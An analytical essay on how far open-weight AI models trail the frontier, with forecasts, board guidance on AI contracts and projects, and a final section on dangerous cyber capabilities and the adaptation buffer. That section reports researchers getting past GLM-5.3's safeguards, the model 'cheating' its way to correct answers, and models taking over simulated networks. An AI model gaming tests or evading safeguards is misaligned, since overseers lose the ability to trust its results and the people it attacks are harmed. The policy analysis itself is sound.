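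The densing law, under which the model size needed for a given performance halves about every three months, provides a rough check. If the first open-weight model to beat Fable 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about as much memory as Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes), fitting the same capability into the 32 gigabytes of an RTX 5090 would take 5.6 halvings, or 17 months. Counting from November 2026, that is about the end of March 2028. Fitting it into a 16-gigabyte laptop would take 20 months, until the summer of 2028. Adding Pateder's delay for real-world use gives a date between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029.

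Pateder's date of 2029 therefore looks reasonable for benchmark-like tasks, while Jin's date is a few months too early on this estimate. Both dates depend on about six more halvings, and both are less likely to hold for factual knowledge, where small models have fallen furthest behind.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

The answer to a public forecasting question can depend heavily on its wording. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, asked Metaculus users the same question for several years. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026. But on 1 January 2025, the best open-weight model on the ECI, DeepSeek-V3, was 9.5 points behind o1, so the question's standard for "frontier" must have been much lower than matching the leader.

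*Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* has the opposite flaw. The question is whether the gap on that science test will be at most 7%. A trader pointed out in a reply that saturation would almost always make the answer yes. Once both models score above 93%, the gap can't exceed 7 points, however much they differ on harder work.

FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) concerns a much more demanding outcome, in which an open-weight model ranks first on a major leaderboard for at least 92 days of 2027, a quarter of the year. In mid-2026 the best open-weight model was about nine points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the highest-placed one on LMArena ranked around 27th. By central ECI scores, no open-weight model led on any day between GPT-4's release and September 2026. A probability of 2% or 3%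 seems high enough, and most of it comes from the chance that the leading laboratories will hold back their best models for much of 2027.

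## What a company board should infer for buying, building and waiting

Company directors approve contracts, budgets and projects, so they need to know how soon a better or cheaper model will make each one look like a mistake. They seldom have to forecast which model will lead a ranking. The claims about repair, price and catch-up are relevant to different decisions, so directors can't rely on a single figure of six to twelve months for all of them.

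### Contracts and the cost of leaving

Suppose an insurer pays $10,000 a month for a model that reads claims, and the supplier offers a discount in return for a fixed price over a longer term. The price claim matters most here, because the work stays the same while the cost of doing it falls. If the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor r each year, a buyer who always paid the current price would pay on average, over t years,

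(1 − r^(−t)) / (t ln r)

of the first day's price. The long contract breaks even if its discount covers the difference. Gundlach and colleagues measured a fivefold to tenfold fall a year, which gives these break-even discounts:

| Contract length | Prices fall fivefold a year | Prices fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18% | 24% |
| 6 months | 31% | 41% |
| 12 months | 50% | 61% |
| 36 months | 79% | 86% |

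The true figures are probably lower, because no company moves to the cheapest model every day, and the price of reaching a benchmark score may fall faster than the price of reading claims. Still, few suppliers are likely to offer 79% off for a three-year commitment. The prices companies actually pay can also fall quickly. The payments company Ramp found that its customers' average price per million tokens dropped 21% in October 2026 alone, according to Inc. Russia, though some of that drop may come from customers choosing cheaper models.

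Closed rivals are usually no more than a few months behind the leader, so a one-year exclusive commitment to a supplier can easily outlast that supplier's lead. The insurer should therefore ask for the right to spend its commitment on the supplier's newer and cheaper models. It also needs enough notice to switch if the supplier withdraws a model for commercial or safety reasons.

A right to leave a supplier is worth little if switching is expensive. Suppose the insurer pays $10,000 a month for its current model, and a rival's model would do the same work for $4,000. If rewriting the instructions, testing the results and repeating the legal review would cost $30,000, the insurer would need five months to recover that cost, and by then a third model may be cheaper still. If the insurer could cut the switching cost to $6,000, it would recover it in one month.

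*Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors, treats a company's limited ability to change suppliers as a warning sign. It suggests tracking the share of AI spending that goes to the three largest suppliers. That share is easy to calculate but doesn't measure how easily a company can switch, since a company can buy everything from one supplier and still be able to leave within a week. Moving one real task to another model as a trial would give a better estimate.

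### Work that makes up for a model's weakness

The repair claim matters most for custom work. Say the insurer's model often misreads handwritten forms, and a contractor offers to build software that catches the errors. If this workaround costs C and saves S a month, it is worth building when

C < S × m,

where m is the number of months it will be in use before a new model makes it needless. For a workaround that costs $50,000 and saves $10,000 a month, the result depends heavily on m:

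| A new model makes it needless after | Gain if it is ready at once | Gain if building takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −$20,000 | −$40,000 |
| 6 months | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| 12 months | $70,000 | $50,000 |

Nobody knows m in advance, but past releases give a rough idea. On a broad index, about half of a model's failures remain after a year of new releases, while on tests where scores are rising steeply, half can disappear within a few months. The following estimates assume a two-year plan and the same chance of a fix every month. If the weakness has an even chance of lasting a year, a workaround that takes two months to build will be in use for about 11 months on average and save about $110,000. If the weakness has an even chance of lasting four months, the workaround will be in use for only four months on average and save $40,000, which is less than it cost.

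The insurer should apply this test only to the part of a project that compensates for the current model's weaknesses. A connection to the claims database, rules about who may see medical records, and a set of past claims with known answers will be just as useful with the next model.

Coding tools have also made it easier for companies to build software they used to buy. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. It found that 32% worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves. The survey can't show whether the software they built was cheaper after a few years of maintenance. A bought product may also improve as its supplier adopts better models, while a company has to pay for each upgrade to software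 it built itself.

### Retesting rejected uses

A company that tried AI for some task and gave up should record why, because the reason determines when to try again. If the model did the work badly, the repair claim applies, and the next flagship is worth a test. If the model worked but cost too much, the company should wait for a new cheap tier. If confidential data had to stay on the company's own servers, it should wait for the next open-weight model that can run on them.

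The best interval between tests depends on what a test costs. Let R be the cost of one test, V the monthly value of the use once it works, and λ the chance per month that a new model makes it work. Testing every τ months costs about R/(λτ) in tests before one succeeds, and the company loses about Vτ/2 because it discovers the success late. The total is smallest when

τ = √(2R / λV).

For a use worth $5,000 a month with an even chance of becoming possible within a year, λ is about 0.058. If a test costs $2,000, the company should repeat it about every four months. If experts have to judge the results and a test costs $20,000, once a year is enough. If a test costs $200, the best interval is a little over a month, but OpenAI has been replacing its main model only about every two months, so in practice the company should test every new model.

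A cheap test is therefore useful in itself. The company can create one by keeping a fixed list of real cases with agreed answers, as a fair test of the repair claim requires, and running each case several times to see whether the model succeeds reliably. It should also run the list for uses it has already accepted, because a new model can be worse at some of them, as Every's reviewers found with GPT-6.2 Astra's writing.

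### When a delay saves time

Some directors ask whether the company should postpone an entire project until the models improve. Astronomers had a similar question about computers. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when a researcher with a fixed budget should put off a long calculation and buy a faster machine later. The paper is partly a joke, but the algebra is sound.

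Let T be the time a project would take if it started today, and let productivity grow at a continuous rate g. After a delay of s months, the work itself takes Te^(−gs), so the project finishes at

s + Te^(−gs).

Delay shortens the finish only if gT is greater than 1, and the best delay is

s = ln(gT) / g.

Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, any calculation that would take less than 26 months finishes soonest if it starts immediately.

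If AI doubles a project team's productivity every year, g is 0.058 a month, and projects shorter than about 17 months should start at once. For a 24-month project, gT is 1.39 and the best delay is about 5.7 months. With that delay, the project finishes after 23 months, one month sooner than if it had started at once.

Even that saving disappears if the team can upgrade midway, which the model rules out. The researcher in the paper buys one computer and keeps it to the end, but a company that uses a model over the internet can often change to a better one. If the same project starts now and the team moves to the latest model every six months, it finishes much earlier:

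| Plan for the 24-month project | Months to finish |
|---|---|
| Start now and never upgrade | 24.0 |
| Wait 5.7 months, then start and never upgrade | 23.0 |
| Start now, upgrade every six months, lose a month of work each time | 18.5 |
| Start now, upgrade every six months at no cost | 16.8 |

Waiting would be the faster plan only if each upgrade stopped work for more than three and a half months. So the case for postponing a project depends largely on how much working time is lost in each switch, which the company can reduce.

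The formula also leaves out learning by doing. A team that starts now discovers which records are missing and which staff will have to change how they work. If those lessons later save more than a month, they outweigh the gain from the best delay. The formula ignores any benefits that arrive before the project is complete. But it considers only time, and a company with little money may prefer to wait for a cheaper project. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same argument about computers, adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. A company that waits for better AI models also risks the trend failing.

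### Companies change more slowly than models

In the formula, g is the growth in how fast a company finishes its work, which can be much slower than the growth in a model's test scores. The best evidence on this difference comes from software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared what happened next.

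Early AI coding tools, which complete a line as the programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and finished releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not.

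Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and managing releases. As an invented example, suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The whole project then takes 74% as long as before, so the team can finish 35% more projects in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could finish only 67% more projects than it did without AI.

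These results make the argument for waiting seem even weaker. If the 30% gain in releases built up evenly over the four years from 2022 to 2026, g was less than 7% a year, and only a project longer than 15 years would finish sooner after a delay. Even at the growth rate for commits, the project would have to take almost four years. These estimates are rough because the study compares people who adopted successive tools and doesn't track a yearly rate. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, which is what many boards are paying for.

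The evidence on whole companies is similar. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of respondents at large companies that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. Eighty per cent said AI had made them personally more productive. These figures are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on closing the gap between using AI and profiting from it, but it has little reason to understate AI's financial benefits.

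*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. According to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an October revision covered almost 9,000 executives in seven countries and found that AI had raised yearly productivity growth by only 0.2%.

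One reason for the small effects is that most firms don't use AI much, or at all. The US Census Bureau has been asking businesses about AI since September 2023, when 3.7% had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, as Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, recounts. The share reached about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so the later figures form a new series:

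| Survey period ending | Wording | US firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 3 May 2026 | the same | 19.5% |
| 4 October 2026 | the same | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in place of AI | 24.2% |
| 1 November 2026 | the same | 25.0% |

These figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's copy of the Census data. The last change followed an executive order that renamed the technology in federal documents. The share of firms that said they did not know whether they used it rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The small drop in mid-October is therefore probably weak evidence about adoption.

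Adoption rose by 7.3 percentage points in just under 11 months under the survey wording used from November 2025 to early October 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in about three more years. Large firms are well ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated an average adoption rate of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census Bureau's detailed AI questions, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

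Other surveys give much higher adoption rates because they sample different companies. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 former participants in a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. A director who hears that "86% of small firms use AI" should ask which firms were surveyed and what they use it for.

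Firms have predicted their use of AI more accurately than its effects. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual adoption at the end of June matched those plans. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, by contrast, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% in 2026 reported that it had. Management's plan to start using a model is therefore more reliable than its forecast of the savings.

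### Acting early or waiting

Some argue that companies should act early because they change more slowly than the technology does. Sandlin and colleagues warn that boards that don't get involved risk letting their organisations fall behind. Tinkoff and colleagues use the term "high performers" for the 6% of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of earnings and significant value. They report that nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. In their view, adoption increasingly depends on how much change an organisation can absorb. Many people compare AI with electricity, which took about four decades to raise productivity in American factories, according to research by the economist Paul David cited by 24 Chasa. It took that long because owners first replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the rest of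 the factory as it was.

The case for waiting is that early buyers pay more for a worse model. They sign contracts just before prices fall and build workarounds that the next model makes unnecessary. One in five McKinsey respondents said operating costs had already limited their organisation's use of AI. And if nine in ten executives see no effect from AI after three years, a company that stayed out has probably not lost much. Gottbrath and colleagues also argue that, when a job is large enough, starting later can mean finishing sooner.

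The evidence for redesign is weaker than it looks, because only 92 respondents were high performers. Companies that already make money from AI also have more reason to reorganise around it, so the profits may have led to the redesign. The history of electricity doesn't show when a particular factory owner should have bought a motor.

The disagreement is about whether the results of an early start will still be useful once the next model arrives. Cleaner data, a fixed list of test cases and staff who know how to check a model's work should be, and they take time to build, so there is a good case for starting on them now. A three-year price commitment or an expensive fix for a model's errors in reading handwriting probably won't be. A board can therefore approve the first kind of spending early and require the second to pay for itself quickly.

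### What board guidance recommends

Sandlin and colleagues give the most specific advice on how often to review AI. They think boards that meet quarterly will find it difficult to keep up, and suggest asking management for reports every month, or every two weeks where necessary. They also want AI on the agenda of the annual strategy retreat and regular reviews of trial projects, each ending in an explicit decision to continue or stop. They suggest 15% to 25% of trials reaching everyday use as an example of a realistic threshold.

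The guide offers no evidence for its reporting intervals, although two of its three named writers are academics. A monthly report makes sense for costs, errors and unapproved tools, which can change at any time. A report every two weeks on what models can do would usually contain nothing new about the company's main supplier. For most companies, a monthly page of figures and a quarterly decision on contracts and rejected uses would be enough, with an extra review after an unusually large release.

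Many boards do much less. In NACD's 2025 survey, 62% of directors said their boards set aside agenda time for AI, but only 23% said their boards had assessed how it might disrupt the company, and about 11% had approved a yearly AI budget. Only 21% had checked where the company was already using AI, which a board needs to know to identify what needs retesting.

Regulators have concentrated on disclosure. In December 2025 an advisory committee of the US Securities and Exchange Commission voted to recommend that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to State of AI's *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*, an anonymous web page. The recommendation is not a rule, and according to the page, the Commission's leadership was sceptical of prescriptive requirements.

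The Gupta Governance Institute's *Directors Dialogue Digest 2026* (2026), from a meeting of directors at Drexel University, concludes more generally that boards need deliberately designed processes as well as awareness of new technology. Corporate Board Member magazine's *As Gen AI Enters The Boardroom, Five Director Must-Dos For 2026* recommends overseeing accuracy continuously instead of approving a system once, which fits the case for retesting. Law firms and consultancies write more about who should oversee AI. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of the boards of America's 100 largest companies have given this oversight to a committee. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* notes that the full board typically oversees the strategy.

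### Questions for management

A director doesn't need to understand how models work to ask:

- Which of our AI contracts run for more than six months, and what discount did we get for the extra time?
- When did we last move a real task to another supplier's model, how long did it take, and what did it cost?
- How much of this project's budget makes up for weaknesses in today's model, and will that part pay for itself within six months?
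- Which uses of AI have we rejected, was the reason quality, price or confidentiality, and when did we last test them?
- If we postpone this project, what could we do in six months that we couldn't do by starting now and upgrading later?
- Which steps do people still have to do, and how much faster would the whole job be if the model's part took no time at all?
- Which trials have we stopped, and what result would make us stop this one?

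## What the lag means for dangerous capabilities

For companies, a short lag mostly means lower prices. But it also means that if a model can break into computer networks today, anyone, including criminals, may soon be able to download an equivalent.

### The adaptation buffer

The *adaptation buffer* is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, introduced the term in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and still have time to prepare. They could teach the operators of power grids and hospitals what to expect, or build the best models into security software before attackers have anything as good. They could also prepare for biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling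 protective equipment. Toner offers these ideas as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

Her argument depends on a distinction between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to watch the frontier only has to follow the few developers with the largest computing clusters. If it wants to keep a particular skill away from terrorists, it has to watch more people every year, because the compute needed for that skill keeps falling.

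*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains why there is a buffer before capabilities spread. As the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, a developer with less compute can eventually train a model as good as the leader's old one, which the paper calls the access effect. But the leader benefits from the same efficiency gains and can train a still better model, so it keeps reaching new capabilities first. This is the performance effect. The paper concludes that the largest developers should test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, and that governments should prepare for those capabilities to spread.

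The buffer ends when people who want to do harm can use the capability without effective safeguards. The clearest case is the release of a model's weights, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and then published them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The buffer can also end without a new release if someone finds a way to make a published model much more capable. Such gains weaken model-level safety measures, which Goemans and colleagues say largely depend on closed models staying ahead of open ones.

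### How far behind open models are in cyber

Epoch AI has a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index, the Cyber ECI. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, October 2026) uses the index to compare open and closed models. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165.

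The six to seven months are counted from those spring releases to October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so it was only four or five months behind at release. By October the closed frontier had reached a score of 171. Epoch AI warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based its July estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* first compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

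In the other tests, a model has to carry out a long attack on a simulated company network without help. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, so the top of AISI's range applies only to the better of the two Chinese models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

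Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cyber capabilities. These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Only a handful of open-weight models are capable enough to determine the lag, and several of these studies tested the same ones.

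AISI warns that its results are not evidence about other capabilities. This matters most for biology, where defences such as vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare than a software update. The lag in biology could be longer, at least for small models, which have fallen furthest behind in factual knowledge, but this would need to be measured before anyone relies on it. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

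### When an open model should match Mythos Preview

One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Adding a measured lag to April gives a date by which an open-weight model should do the same:

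| Assumed lag | Source of the lag | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | AISI, short tasks | August 2026 |
| 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, Cyber ECI | October or November 2026 |
| 6 to 10 months | AISI, most of 2025 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months behind the trend | Epoch AI, without the Mythos jump | May or June 2027 |

The last row allows for how unusual Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI found that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores since early 2025. On that trend, closed models would have reached its level only in November 2026, and a follower six to seven months behind the trend would reach it in spring 2027. AISI also cautions that its lag estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

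As of early December, no open-weight model seems to have publicly completed the network. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.3 is stronger, but the nearest evidence comes from a different test. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran it on 13 simulated multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 could complete all 32 steps of the network, and no attempt has been published.

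GLM-5.3 may already have matched Mythos Preview on shorter tasks. On ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference of six in 410 could easily be chance. Under the lenient rule that Epoch used for its four-month figure, this would count as a match after four months. On the Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3 is still five points short. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for a competitor of Z.ai, and their evidence is mainly about finding and exploiting individual flaws, where the case for a match is strongest.

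A new buffer period has meanwhile begun. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and an error in AISI's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended.

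GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September, about three months before the announcement. If open models are six to seven months behind it, they will reach the same level in March or early April 2027, and anyone who first heard of the result in December has three to four months before then. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide release and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Publishing the test result on the day Astra went on sale would have added almost as much time as delaying the next open model by three months.

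### What a pause can gain

Some developers' safety commitments also depend on the lag. Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

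Whether Anthropic has such a lead depends on the measure. Its newest flagship was level with OpenAI's on Epoch's index in November, while the best open-weight model was about three months behind by Raschka's count. In cybersecurity, Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend but only three points ahead of GPT-5.5. A company could justify continuing by comparing itself with its closest rival, or stopping by comparing itself with the trend. The commitment would be much easier to check if it specified the test, the competitor, the number of months and whether unreleased models count.

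Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for gaining an "extra year or two". Measured cyber lags of four to seven months are much shorter than that, and a developer that pauses alone can't gain more than its own lead. Suppose it would reach a dangerous level on date T and its nearest rival would reach it L months later. If the developer pauses for P months, the level first appears at the earlier of T + P and T + L, so the delay is

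min(P, L).

Anthropic's hidden lead with Mythos in early 2026 was about ten weeks on general capability, if the estimates are right. If Anthropic had paused for a year, a rival would have reached that level about ten weeks after Mythos did, and Anthropic would have been without it for the remaining 42 weeks.

If several developers pause together, L becomes their lead over the first developer outside the agreement. If every American laboratory joined, L would be their lead over China, a lead that has averaged seven months on Epoch's general index. An extra year or two would therefore probably need Chinese participation or a much longer Chinese lag, which fits the essay's call for global cooperation as well as coordination within the industry.

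The formula assumes that rivals keep up their pace when the leader stops. That may be too pessimistic, because followers learn from the leader's releases and sometimes train on its outputs. If every laboratory that followers learn from paused, the followers would slow down too, and the pause could gain more time than L, though nobody has measured how much more.

### Restricting access or preparing for its loss

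One response to short lags is to give up on restriction and prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that it is no longer possible to keep these skills from malicious users. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argued more generally that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks useful applications. They urged governments to also work on *adaptation*, or reducing the harm expected from a capability once it has spread to a given extent.

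Long-term restriction would also be difficult. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and was enforceable only because the weapons need enriched uranium, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. AI has no comparable bottleneck once a model is small enough to run at home. Restriction can also hurt defenders, who use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

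The other response is that a lag of a few months is worth having. Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in the same article, says attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best example of what defenders can do with a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI saw a spike in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities after the model appeared. The 10,000 figure comes from Anthropic, which chose the restriction, and neither finding shows how many of the flaws have been fixed.

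These positions differ less than they seem to. Toner rejects indefinite restriction as ineffective and a threat to freedom, but she supports short delays. She says many people who call for nonproliferation turn out to want only a year or two. She also doubts that the buffer will be enough if several dangerous capabilities arrive at once. The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm a delay would do and whether defenders would use the time.

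The case for delay seems strongest when defenders already have access to the restricted model and a definite list of things to fix. It is weaker for flaws that are discovered later. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after the browser's developers had repaired them but before the repairs reached users. Holding back GLM-5.3 for another few months would have protected those users only for that time. After that, they would have needed faster updates, which Firefox's developers could have worked on during the delay.
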